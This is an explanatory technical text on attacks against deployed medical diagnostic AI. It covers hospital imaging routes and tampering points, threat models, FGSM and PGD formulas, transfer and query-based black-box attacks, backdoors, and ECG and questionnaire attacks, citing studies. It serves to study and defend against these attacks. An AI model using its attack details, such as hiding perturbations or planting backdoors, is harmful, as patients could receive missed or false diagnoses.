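# Protecting deployed medical AI against adversarial attack and detecting abnormal outputs

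## How a diagnostic model runs in a hospital and where it can be attacked

Diagnostic AI is software that takes in a patient's data, such as a scan, a recording of the heart's electrical activity (ECG) or a clinical note, and returns a finding or a probability of disease. Most of it relies on machine learning, which has two phases. In training, an algorithm reads many images together with their correct labels and learns a function that maps an image to a label, which becomes the trained model (Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat, 2021, *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*). In inference, the hospital runs the trained model on new patients' data. Of the 692 AI algorithms the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 2023, 531 were for radiology (Chatterjee, Duda and colleagues, 2024, *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis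 and Reporting*).

A model in clinical use can give a wrong answer with or without an attack. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing the whole route a scan takes through the hospital, because many of the places where someone could interfere are outside the model.

### The route of one head CT

A patient comes to an emergency department after a fall, and the doctor orders a CT scan of the head to look for bleeding inside the skull (intracranial haemorrhage).

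At the scanner, a technologist picks the patient from a list, takes the images, checks them and sends them on. The images travel as DICOM, the standard format and protocol for medical images since 1993. A DICOM file holds the pixels and a long list of labelled fields, including the patient's name, the type of scan, the time and the device's serial number. Technologists, maintenance staff and outside engineers all have access to the scanner, and could change its settings or attach images to the wrong patient. Images can also be attached to the wrong patient by accident. *Securing Picture Archiving and Communication System (PACS)* (Cawthra, Hodges and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes correcting a wrongly picked list entry among the standard tasks of an imaging department.

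The images arrive in the PACS (picture archiving and communication system), which stores them and sends them to the rest of the hospital. Cawthra and colleagues list many people who can reach it, including technologists, clinicians, system administrators, device managers and general IT staff, as well as outside software vendors and radiologists who read scans remotely. Someone with write access could replace an image, delete it or edit its labelled fields. For a hospital without safeguards, Cawthra and colleagues rate misuse of legitimate access and credential theft as highly likely, and alteration of data in transit as moderately likely.

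DICOM itself offers little protection, because the standard makes proof of identity optional when two systems connect. In January 2026 Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, searched the public internet for DICOM services and found 6,646 addresses that appeared to run one. They discarded 2,625 of these as decoys, network sensors and malformed responders. Of the remainder, 3,979 accepted an unencrypted connection without any credentials. The researchers presume that an outsider could use such a connection to read, insert or replace records, or to overload the server. They tested only connectivity and never tried to open a patient's record, so the count does not show how many of the services hold clinical images. About half of the services they had reached in January no longer responded in April, which they attribute largely to temporary installations and changing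 addresses.

**The routing server.** Software then selects the scans to send to the model. Chatterjee and colleagues describe this step for a model that measures liver fat on abdominal CT in a US health system. The archive selects examinations by billing code, filters the image series by their DICOM fields and sends them to a cloud server, where a program checks slice thickness before the model runs. Other hospitals keep the server on site. *Artificial intelligence for MRI diagnosis of joints* describes one such installation, which can also select scans by the descriptions in their DICOM fields. However, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiological societies, warns that series names vary widely and that fields may be missing. Because selection depends on these fields, an administrator, a vendor or an intruder can keep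 a scan from reaching the model by editing one field, without changing the image itself.

Scans also get lost here without an attack. Over 60 days, Chatterjee and colleagues counted 3,178 examinations that appeared eligible based on their codes. Of these, 2,697 reached the server. The technical check rejected 1,706 of those, and the model ran on the remaining 991. The archive and the reporting system received 784 results. Network errors stopped the other 207, in batches.

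The **inference component** takes in the patient's data, runs the trained model and returns a result. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* (Mabit, Lepoittevin and colleagues, 2025) describes this component in qER, a head-CT product from the Indian company Qure.ai. One module converts the scan into a set of images, a neural network estimates the probability of a bleed on each slice, and another module combines the slice values into one result for the whole scan. The maker's engineers have access to the component, as do the hospital's IT staff or the cloud provider, depending on where the software runs. They could swap the model file, or change the conversion step so that the model receives images unlike those it was trained on.

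*A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) explains that the same product gives each scan a score between 0 and 1. The software reports a finding if the score is above the operating threshold. Anyone who can edit the configuration can raise this threshold so that bleeds go unreported, even though the model is intact.

**The worklist.** If the score exceeds the threshold, the radiologist sees a flag beside the scan in the worklist and an extra image outlining the suspected bleed. Radiologists, worklist administrators and anyone who can write to the archive that returns the extra image have access to this last step. The flag can change the order in which scans are read. *The impact on clinical outcomes after 1 year of implementation* describes an emergency department that read scans in order of arrival until it installed such a product,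 and by urgency afterwards. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* reports figures from a review of 38 studies of triage software by Momin and colleagues, in which products that reordered the list cut turnaround time by 43.7%, compared with 7.6% for products that only showed a notice. If a flag is missing, the radiologist still receives the scan, but a patient with a bleed may wait behind patients without one.

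### Measuring how often the model is right

The following counts are invented. They describe 1,000 head CTs, of which 100 show a bleed.

| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| No flag | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of bleeds that the software flags (90 of 100, or 90%). *Specificity* is the share of scans without a bleed that it leaves unflagged (855 of 900, or 95%). The *false alarm rate* is the share of scans without a bleed that it flags (45 of 900, or 5%). The *positive predictive value* is the share of flags that are correct (90 of 135, or 67%), and it depends on how common bleeds are. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients had a bleed, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 18 correct flags and 49 false ones, and the positive predictive value would fall to 27%.

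All four measures change with the threshold. If a higher threshold leaves 70 correct flags and 9 false ones, the false alarm rate drops to 1%, but the software misses 30 bleeds instead of 10. The *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen scan with a bleed gets a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Kulkarni and colleagues caution that the AUC can look too favourable when the disease is rare. It is also a weak security check because it does not depend on the threshold in use, so it stays the same when someone tampers with that threshold.

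In practice, a large share of flags are false, about four in ten in the three studies below, so a few more added by an attacker would not stand out to radiologists. Pettet and colleagues audited 1,315 scans from 44 UK hospitals. The software flagged 96 of the 112 scans in which the reviewing radiologist saw a bleed, and 69 in which the radiologist saw none, for a positive predictive value of 58.2%. Some of the authors work for the software's maker, and a single reviewer, who could see the software's output, judged each scan. Mabit and colleagues found a positive predictive value of 65.4% among 682 trauma patients in Poitiers. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model* reports 56.7% for a detector built into the CT scanner, although sensitivity and specificity were both at least 90%.

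### The threat model

A threat model is a set of assumptions about the attacker. Without one, saying that an attack "works" means little. Specifying one means answering four questions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, provides the vocabulary for most of the answers.

The taxonomy separates three goals an attacker may have. An attack on integrity makes the model give answers that suit the attacker, such as not flagging a particular patient. An attack on availability stops or slows the service. An attack on privacy extracts information about the training data or the model.

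Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of it, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the internals and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Many cases fall in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the learned parameters. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, and justify white-box experiments as a test against the worst case.

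An attacker may change the scan, the labelled fields, the training data, the model's parameters or the source code. Changing each one requires a different kind of access.

An attacker learns more from an exact score than from a flag, because the score shows whether a small change to the scan brought the attacker closer to the goal. Hospital users may not see the score at all, and Pettet and colleagues had no access to it even for their audit. The outline around the suspected bleed can also help an attacker. *SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security research on healthcare AI, lists access to such explanations as a separate capability, since an attacker can use them to strengthen other attacks.

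An attacker's knowledge and access have to be assessed together, for the same person. Someone with a stolen PACS administrator's password can change any stored image and see the resulting flag, but may know nothing about the model. An engineer at the company that made the model may know every parameter but have no access to a given hospital's archive. If an experiment assumes both full knowledge of the model and free control of every pixel, its success rate does not apply to an attacker who has only one of these.

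### Attacks at inference and attacks in training

Attacks at inference leave the trained model unchanged. The best-known kind alters the input. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that the model errs although the correct answer has not changed. For example, very small computed changes to a scan's pixels can stop the software from reporting a bleed that a radiologist can still see. Painting a bleed into a healthy scan is different because it changes what the image shows, and *CT-GAN* (2019) points out that both the radiologist and the referring physician then believe the altered image.

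In model extraction, an attacker submits many inputs to the model and uses the recorded answers to learn how it works or to build an imitation. This does not itself give any patient a wrong result, but the attacker can then use the imitation as a surrogate model to prepare altered inputs before sending any to the hospital.

A denial-of-service attack delays the model's answer or prevents it. An attacker can flood the server with requests or send inputs that take an unusual amount of computation to process, which Vassilev and colleagues call an energy-latency attack. Of the studies that Chang and colleagues surveyed, 43.8% dealt with altered inputs and only 8.2% with availability. Yet the best-documented attacks on hospitals are attacks on availability. Yaben and colleagues cite the 2024 ransomware attacks on Ascension Health and Change Healthcare, which required no knowledge of machine learning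 and forced hospitals to cancel procedures and divert ambulances.

Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker inserts or modifies training examples, or changes the model's parameters directly, so the model is already faulty when the hospital installs it. Poisoning can make the model worse for everyone or only in a few cases the attacker chooses.

A backdoor attack involves both training and inference. During training, the attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to some of the images so that the model learns to associate it with a chosen answer, such as "no bleed". At inference, the model behaves normally on ordinary scans but returns the chosen answer when a scan contains the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both the training data and the inputs at inference, though an attacker who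 controls the training code can also plant a backdoor. A hospital that tests the product on its own past scans before installation will probably miss the backdoor, because those scans do not contain the trigger.

### Three causes of a wrong output

If a flag appears but the radiologist finds no bleed, the cause is an attack, an ordinary model error, drift or a technical fault. In an attack, someone has altered the input, the model or a connection. In an ordinary model error, every component worked as intended but the model's prediction was wrong for this patient. Drift is a change over time in the inputs, in how common the disease is, or in the relation between input and disease. Technical faults include a broken connection, a missing series or a defective scanner.

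All of these look the same on the screen, but ordinary errors do follow patterns. In the UK audit, 15 of the 69 false flags fell on tumours and 14 on calcified structures, and 9 of the 16 misses were bleeds in the subarachnoid space around the brain, most of them tiny. *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* reports much the same pattern for its algorithm. A false flag on a calcified spot is therefore easy to explain without an attack.

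The hospital also needs evidence from outside the image. It can run the same file again on a verified copy of the software with the intended threshold. If the answer changes, the problem lies in the installation. This check cannot reveal a backdoor that came with the product, because the verified copy contains it too. The hospital can also compare the archived file with the copy on the scanner. If they differ, the file was changed along the way, possibly by an attacker, a failed transfer or a member of staff making a legitimate correction. Finally, it can look at other scans from the same hours, since faults tend to affect many scans at once and drift is visible only across many scans.

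When an unusual artefact, such as bright streaks across one side of the brain, appears on a scan and the software reports a bleed where there is none, ordinary error is a better first guess than tampering. Motion artefacts were the most common reason for false flags in the UK audit (21 of 69), and the maker warns that artefacts and metal implants can make the output inaccurate. In Poitiers, 9 of the 46 false flags came from beam hardening, a distortion caused by dense material such as bone or metal. *Motion artifacts and image quality in stroke MRI* reports that motion lowered an AI tool's accuracy for haemorrhage from 88% to 67% on MRI scans of stroke patients, while human readers' accuracy fell only from 100% to 93%. Not every product is equally sensitive to artefacts. The study of the scanner-integrated detector, with 435 scans, found no relevant difference in images with artefacts.

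Further facts can change the first guess. If the technologist remembers that the patient moved, ordinary error remains the explanation. If every scan from that machine has shown the same streaks since the morning, the scanner has a fault, and the hospital should repair it before anyone blames the model. If the copy on the scanner is clean, the streaks arose later, and the hospital has to check the access logs to find out whether a transfer failed or a person changed the file. If scans from unrelated patients and different scanners all had an identical mark, and the model gave the same wrong answer each time, that would suggest a backdoor. If nobody has kept the scanner's copy or the logs, the hospital may have to record the cause as unknown.

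## Small computed changes to the input

An attacker who can alter a scan before it reaches the model can calculate which alteration will do the most damage. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) traces the discovery of these altered inputs, called adversarial examples, to earlier work on everyday photographs, where some altered pictures looked identical to the originals. Researchers have since applied the same methods to retinal photographs, X-rays, ECGs and medical questionnaires.

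### The search for the largest loss

During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a number called the loss, which grows as the probability the model gives the correct label falls. A common loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. If a scan shows a bleed, the loss is 0.11 when the model gives "bleed" a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 when it gives 0.1.

An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image instead, to make the loss as large as possible. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, write this search as

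$$x_{adv} = \underset{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}{\arg\max}\; \ell(h(x'), y)$$

Here x is the original image, written as a list of pixel values, x′ is any altered version of it, y is the correct label, h is the model and ℓ is the loss. The condition under "arg max" uses the L∞ norm (the double bars with the infinity sign) to limit the largest change to any single pixel to the perturbation budget ε. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a budget of 1/255 lets the attacker shift every pixel by up to one grey level of an 8-bit image. On a scale from −1 to 1, which many researchers prefer, the same budget allows half a grey level, so budgets from studies that use different scales can be compared only after conversion.

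The formula includes no check that the correct answer stays the same when the input changes. Researchers assume the answer stays the same because the budget is small. That assumption is reasonable for a change of one grey level on an X-ray, but much less so for changes to the answers in a questionnaire.

This version of the attack is untargeted, meaning the attacker accepts any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label. If the model has only two labels, such as "bleed" and "no bleed", the two attacks are the same.

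For a neural network, finding the exact maximum is usually too hard, so attackers approximate it. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x\, \ell(h(x), y))$$

The gradient ∇ₓℓ gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter. The sign function keeps only whether that rate is positive or negative. The attacker brightens a pixel by ε where brightening raises the loss, and darkens it by ε where darkening does. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the network, as in training, but requires white-box access.

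The gradient of a neural network changes as the image changes, so the direction that was best at the start may be poor a little further on. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x^{t} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^{t-1} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x\, \ell(h(x^{t-1}), y))\right)$$

The attacker starts from a random point within the budget and moves each pixel by the step size α. The projection Π then moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to the limit. Ma and colleagues took 20 steps of ε/10. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) combines this search with a second one, for parameters that keep the loss low even on the worst altered input. This combination is the basis of the defence called adversarial training. PGD does not necessarily find the worst input, so a model that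 withstands it may still fail on another change within the same budget.

### Why one grey level can be enough

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect with a linear model, for which FGSM finds the exact maximum. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

Suppose a model takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 values between 0 and 1. It multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the products, plus a constant, to get a number z called the logit. The function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the logit into a probability. Every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02, and for one scan with a bleed the logit is 2, which gives a probability of 0.88.

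The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by one grey level (1/255) and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the logit by 0.02/255, or about 0.00008, so the 50,176 pixels together lower it by about 3.9. The logit drops from 2 to −1.9 and the probability from 0.88 to 0.13. With an operating threshold of 0.5, the software no longer flags the bleed.

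Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each pixel becomes one grey level brighter or darker. Most contributions cancel out, and the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of pixels. That square root is 224, so the logit moves by about 224 × 0.02/255, or 0.018, and the probability stays at 0.88. The coordinated alteration also changes each pixel by one grey level, but it moves the logit 224 times as far.

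Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, made a similar comparison with real networks. On retinal photographs, PGD with a budget of about 2.5 grey levels reduced a model's AUC from 0.86 to 0.56. When the researchers shuffled the same pixel changes to random positions, the AUC was 0.85. At a larger budget of about 7.7 grey levels, shuffled FGSM changes alone reduced the AUC to 0.73, so part of the damage at that budget came from noise degrading the image.

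The linear explanation is incomplete because many neural networks behave linearly only within small regions of the input space and change their behaviour at the borders. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its altered version lie in different regions, whereas they would lie in the same one if the explanation held fully. It also reports that the path between them crosses more borders than a path in a random direction. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* mentions other proposed causes, including too little training data for problems with so many inputs. The worked example therefore shows that many tiny weights are enough to produce the effect, but not that they are the whole cause in a deep network.

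### White-box attacks on medical image models

Ma and colleagues attacked three models, which looked for diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes) on retinal photographs, pneumothorax (air around the lung) on chest X-rays, and melanoma on magnified photographs of the skin. Each model was a ResNet-50, a convolutional network already trained on the everyday photographs of ImageNet, which they trained further on between 18,438 and 75,397 medical images. They attacked the test images, from 533 for skin to 10,644 for the retina, with full knowledge of the model and budgets from 0.2/255 to 5/255. At a budget of 1/255, the models' accuracy was as follows:

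| | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.0% | 94.0% | 87.6% |
| FGSM | 1.2% | 1.9% | 30.0% |
| PGD | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

Models with more labels did even worse. At 0.3/255, FGSM left the chest model with 16% accuracy with two classes, 10% with three and 3% with four. Saving the input in an ordinary 8-bit file would round a change that small to zero, so the attack works only if the attacker can pass the altered numbers directly to the network or the file format stores finer steps.

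The chest result needs some care because the model was weak before it was attacked. Its AUC was only 0.61, and its accuracy was as high as 94% probably because most of the X-rays showed no pneumothorax. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018) reports the same result for its own, stronger pneumothorax model. That model had an AUC of 0.936, and a white-box PGD attack also reduced its accuracy to 0%.

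Ma and colleagues conclude that medical models are easier to attack than models for natural images. They write that attacks on natural-image models often need a budget above 8/255, but that figure comes from another study and refers to targeted attacks. Making a model with many labels choose one particular wrong label is harder than making a two-label model err, so the two budgets are not directly comparable.

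Ma and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. The first is that medical images have rich biological textures, and some have unusually large areas where a small change strongly affects the output. They call this a partial answer, since natural images can also have complex textures. They give more weight to the second explanation, the size of the network. A network designed for a thousand kinds of everyday object may be far too complex for a simple medical task, and its loss can then rise steeply around each image. Their plots show steeper rises around the medical images than around the natural ones. However, every medical model in the study was a ResNet-50, so the study did not test whether a smaller network would help.

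Bortsova and colleagues doubt that the conclusion applies to attackers without access to the model. In their black-box tests, the changes became visible before the attacks worked well. They add that the difficulty of an attack is hard to compare between types of image, because a change of a given size that does more damage on one type may also be easier to see there.

### Attacks without access to the model

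An attacker who does not know the target model's parameters cannot compute its gradient. The attacker can instead train a surrogate model for the same task, compute the altered image on the surrogate and send it to the target. If the target errs too, the attack has transferred. The attacker does not have to query the target beforehand, so the hospital has no unusual series of requests to notice.

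Transfer works when the two models divide the inputs in similar ways. A change that pushes an image over the border between "disease" and "no disease" in one model will then probably do the same in the other. Bortsova and colleagues tested what makes two models similar enough for this to happen. They trained pairs of target and surrogate models on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes, using two network architectures. Some networks were pretrained on ImageNet and others started from random weights. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most about 2.5 grey levels. Each value in the table is the target's AUC, averaged over FGSM and PGD.

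| | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained target, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Both pretrained, same architecture | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Both pretrained, different architecture | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Target with random start, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Both with random start, same architecture | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Both with random start, different architecture | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

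An AUC of 0.00 means that every diseased retina received a lower score than every healthy one. Shared pretraining made the attack much stronger on retinal images and chest X-rays, even between different architectures, but weaker on lymph node images. Bortsova and colleagues note that pretraining had not improved the lymph node model, and suggest that a network that benefits more from ImageNet pretraining also retains more of what it learned from it. An attacker who guesses wrong about pretraining loses much of the effect. Against the pretrained retinal model, a randomly initialized surrogate of the same architecture lowered the AUC only to 0.80.

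Access to the target's training images also helps an attacker. With random starts and the same architecture, a surrogate trained on the same retinal images as the target lowered the AUC to 0.44. A surrogate trained on other patients from the same collection lowered it to 0.56, and with half as many of those patients the AUC was 0.75. For lymph nodes, the AUC under attack was 0.41 when the surrogate and target shared training images and 0.67 when they did not. According to Bortsova and colleagues, earlier studies of black-box attacks on medical models had all given the attacker the target's own training data. In one of these studies, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, black-box attacks reduced the AUC to below 0.10 on all three tasks. An outsider attacking a product trained on private hospital data would probably do worse.

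The attack can still work when the training data is private. When the target had only a tenth of the usual training images and the surrogate had a larger, separate set, attacks on the pretrained retinal model reduced its AUC from 0.88 to 0.13. The AUC of the randomly initialized model hardly changed (0.61 to 0.60), but that model performed too poorly to be useful. A manufacturer that gives up pretraining to make attacks harder to transfer may therefore get a worse product.

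The other method is to query the model repeatedly with altered images, record the answers and keep the changes that help. The attacker can also use the answers to build a surrogate model, a technique called model extraction. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (Liu, 2025) describes an experiment by Papernot and colleagues in which more than 84% of the altered inputs misled the target model, using only its predicted labels.

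In the linear example above, an exact score reveals much more to an attacker than a flag does. Changing one pixel by one grey level moves the probability by less than 0.00001. If the software returned the exact score, an attacker could find the sign of every weight in about 50,000 queries. If it rounded the score to two decimals, testing single pixels would reveal almost nothing, and the attacker would have to change many pixels at once. A flag reveals even less than a rounded score. Limiting the number of queries therefore matters most where a system returns detailed scores.

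The studies described so far attacked convolutional networks. Many newer models are transformers, which relate distant parts of an image to one another. Some are foundation models, which are trained on large, varied collections of data and then adapted to particular tasks. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) compared four convolutional networks with three vision transformers on medical images. Attacks designed on one transformer and used against another succeeded in 84.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset.

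These percentages are weak evidence about diagnostic models, because all seven networks had ImageNet weights and no further training for the medical tasks. Curl and colleagues also counted every input that a model misclassified after the attack as a success, including inputs it would have misclassified anyway. A network trained only on everyday objects will misclassify most tissue types and skin lesions without any attack. Consistent with this, the success rate among the transformers was almost unrelated to the size of the change (a correlation of 0.01), although in the studies of trained medical models larger changes generally did more damage.

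A useful test starts with a model that performs the medical task well, reports the model's accuracy without an attack, and counts only the inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. The comparison by Curl and colleagues meets none of these conditions, so it does not show whether medical transformers and foundation models are easier or harder to attack than the older networks.

### Universal patterns, patches and single pixels

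FGSM and PGD compute a new change for every image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that misleads the model on most images it is added to. The attacker needs a set of example images to find the pattern, but can then use it on new images without further computation or any knowledge of the patient. *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification* (2021) computed such patterns without access to the models' internals. It tested three network architectures on images of skin lesions, chest X-rays and OCT scans (cross-sections of the retina).

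In a hospital, someone who controls the conversion step in the inference component could add the same pattern to every scan. This pattern can mislead even a model that nobody has tampered with, so an identical mark on scans from unrelated patients does not prove that the model has a backdoor.

An adversarial patch is a small, plainly visible area of an image in which the attacker may change the pixels by any amount. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* reports that patches reduced accuracy on retinal, chest and skin images to below 1% in white-box tests and below 10% in black-box tests. As a control, the researchers pasted in patches made from a real image that the model had assigned to the attacker's target class with great confidence. Accuracy then remained between 67.5% and 92.1%, so covering part of the image explains only a small part of the effect. A radiologist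 would see an adversarial patch and might ignore it, but no one would see it if the system processed images without a human reader.

The attacker may also limit the number of altered pixels, a measure known as the L0 norm. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) covers 32 studies of attacks that change one pixel or very few. Gradients are of limited use for choosing the pixels, because each pixel is either changed or not. Most attackers therefore run an evolutionary search, in which they test many candidate pixels and colours, keep the most damaging and create new candidates from those.

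Changing one pixel from black to white would move the logit of the linear model described earlier by only 0.02, and the attacker needs a shift of 2. A one-pixel attack requires a network in which single pixels have far more influence. Morshed and colleagues note that this is more common with low-resolution images and shallow networks, and they criticise the field for overusing toy benchmarks. A result on a thumbnail is therefore weak evidence about a full-size X-ray, where each pixel holds a much smaller share of the information.

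### ECGs and questionnaires

An ECG is a curve over time, and an attack that is hard to see on an image can be obvious on a curve. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, found that ordinary PGD adds small square steps to the trace that no heart could produce. To make the change smooth, at each step of their search for an attack they averaged its value at every moment with the neighbouring values before adding it to the trace. The final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* as *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020).

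Han and colleagues attacked a 13-layer network that sorted short single-lead ECG recordings into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), other rhythms and noise. The network had an accuracy of 88%, and they had white-box access to it. They altered the test recordings, aiming to have atrial fibrillation labeled "normal", the mistake most likely to leave a patient untreated. For the other recordings, they accepted any wrong label. The attack changed the label of 74% of the recordings that the network had classified correctly.

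The researchers then tested the altered traces on two clinicians. Shown 250 pairs of original and altered recordings, the clinicians judged on average that 246.5 pairs belonged to the same class, so the alterations had not changed the correct answer. In a separate test of telling altered traces from originals, they identified 95% of the traces altered with ordinary PGD and 62% of the smooth ones. Guessing would give about 50%, so the smooth changes were hard to see but not invisible.

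The attack also does not require exact values. When Han and colleagues added random noise to the altered recordings and smoothed them again, this still produced working adversarial examples for 87.6% of the recordings they had attacked. Slight interference between the attacker and the model would therefore not reliably undo the attack.

*ECGadv* (2019) compared ways of measuring how visible a change to an ECG is. Most participants in an online survey found changes less noticeable when the attack limited their roughness than when it limited their overall size (the L2 norm, the square root of the summed squared changes). Three cardiologists gave the altered traces the same labels as the originals. They saw the subtle changes but thought the instrument might have caused them.

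Both experiments altered stored recordings. Altering the signal during measurement is harder because the attacker must work within the equipment's physical limits. *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021) introduces "adversarial beats", which are changes designed to work within such limits.

An altered questionnaire answer has to make medical sense on its own and together with the other answers. Liu attacked a research system that chooses each question based on the previous answers and then predicts whether the respondent will die within four years. The data came from the US National Health Interview Survey, with 50 variables per person. To keep the altered answers plausible, Liu wrote 247 rules, such as that a pregnant respondent must be female and between 15 and 50 years old. Software adjusted any altered answers that broke a rule.

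In a white-box test on 1,000 respondents whom the system had classified correctly, FGSM changed the prediction in 33% of cases and the strongest method in 65%. These figures are averages over seven limits on how far each answer could be moved, from 0.1 to 2.0 on a scale from −1 to 1. The largest limit allows an answer to move from one end of its range to the other, and Liu concedes that staff could easily spot large changes, such as an age of 60 instead of 20. The results at the smallest limit, 5% of the range, are more relevant to an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed. Success rates at that limit were between 18% and 37%.

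Liu reports a 97.6% success rate in generating plausible answers, but the plausibility check is weaker than that figure suggests. The figure is the share of combinations of attack method and budget that passed a check of physiological limits (41 of 42), not the share of respondents with believable answers. Some of the rules would also reject real patients. One caps systolic blood pressure at 140 for people under 60, and many people with high blood pressure exceed that.

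An attack on a questionnaire fits the definition of an adversarial example only if the changes are too small or too irrelevant to alter what a competent doctor would conclude from the answers. A change of one grey level on an X-ray has no medical meaning, so the model should ignore it. But if someone changes "smoker" to "non-smoker", even an ideal model would predict a lower risk, so the attack is closer to ordinary falsification of records.

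### What a radiologist would notice

Researchers often call their changes imperceptible without much testing. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* calls its PGD changes imperceptible as a qualitative judgement. Bortsova and colleagues compared altered and original images side by side and calculated a similarity score. At a budget of about 2.5 grey levels, they could already see a subtle change on the chest X-rays and almost none on the retinal and lymph node images. They acknowledge that no score fully captures what people see and that no accepted cut-off exists, and they recommend a blinded study with medical experts.

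In clinical reading, the radiologist normally has no untouched original to compare with, which makes a change harder to spot. But unlike someone viewing a side-by-side comparison, the radiologist can adjust the contrast window, the range of stored values that the screen spreads from black to white, and this can make a change easier to spot.

Suppose a CT scan has 4,096 possible values and the attacker changes each pixel by 1/255 of that range, or about 16 units. On a screen that shows the full range, the brightness changes by one grey level. But radiologists looking for a bleed commonly use a window of about 80 units. There, 16 units is a fifth of the range from black to white, or about 51 grey levels, and the image would look obviously wrong.

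If the attacker instead changes the copy that the software has already converted to this narrow window, one grey level equals only 0.3 units. CT images normally store whole units, so a change this small would disappear if the attacker wrote it back to the archive. A change of one whole unit would remain and appear as about three grey levels in the brain window, where the scan's ordinary noise would probably hide it.

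Whether anyone can notice the change therefore depends on which copy of the scan the attacker alters. If the attacker alters the archived file, every radiologist who opens the scan views the altered image, at whatever window settings they choose. If the attacker alters only the copy sent to the model, the radiologist reads the original, and even a crude change goes unnoticed unless someone compares the two copies.

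## Tampering with scans, model files and interfaces, and the checks against it

An attacker who can write to the archive can make visible changes to a scan, using generative software to add or erase a tumour. The radiologist then reads the same false image as the model. The attacker can also replace the model file, or send the model thousands of inputs to learn how it responds. Most checks against these attacks come from ordinary information security. They verify that a file is still the one its producer released and identify who is querying the model, without requiring anyone to judge whether a diagnosis is plausible.

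### Forged findings and adversarial examples

An adversarial example changes the model's answer without changing what the image shows. If someone alters a healthy patient's X-ray this way so that the model reports a disease, a radiologist who opens the file still sees a healthy chest and can overrule the model. A forged finding changes what the image shows, so it misleads the human reader as well. Mangaokar, Pu and colleagues (2021) give this as their reason for studying forgeries in *Jekyll*.

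The line between an adversarial example and a forgery is harder to draw for a faint nodule. Suppose a lung nodule on a CT scan is 100 units denser than the tissue around it, and an attacker darkens its pixels until it disappears. If the "correct answer" in the definition of an adversarial example means the truth about the patient, the altered scan is an adversarial example, because the patient still has the nodule. If it means what a competent reader would conclude from the image, the correct answer has changed to "no nodule", and the scan is a forgery. The second meaning is more useful because the model has only the image to work from and could only guess at a nodule that isn't visible.

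A perturbation budget that makes sense for a large, dense tumour can be too large for a faint one. On a scan with 4,096 possible values, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each pixel by about 128 units, more than enough to erase this nodule. A model that kept its answer under every change within that budget would have to give the same answer with and without the nodule.

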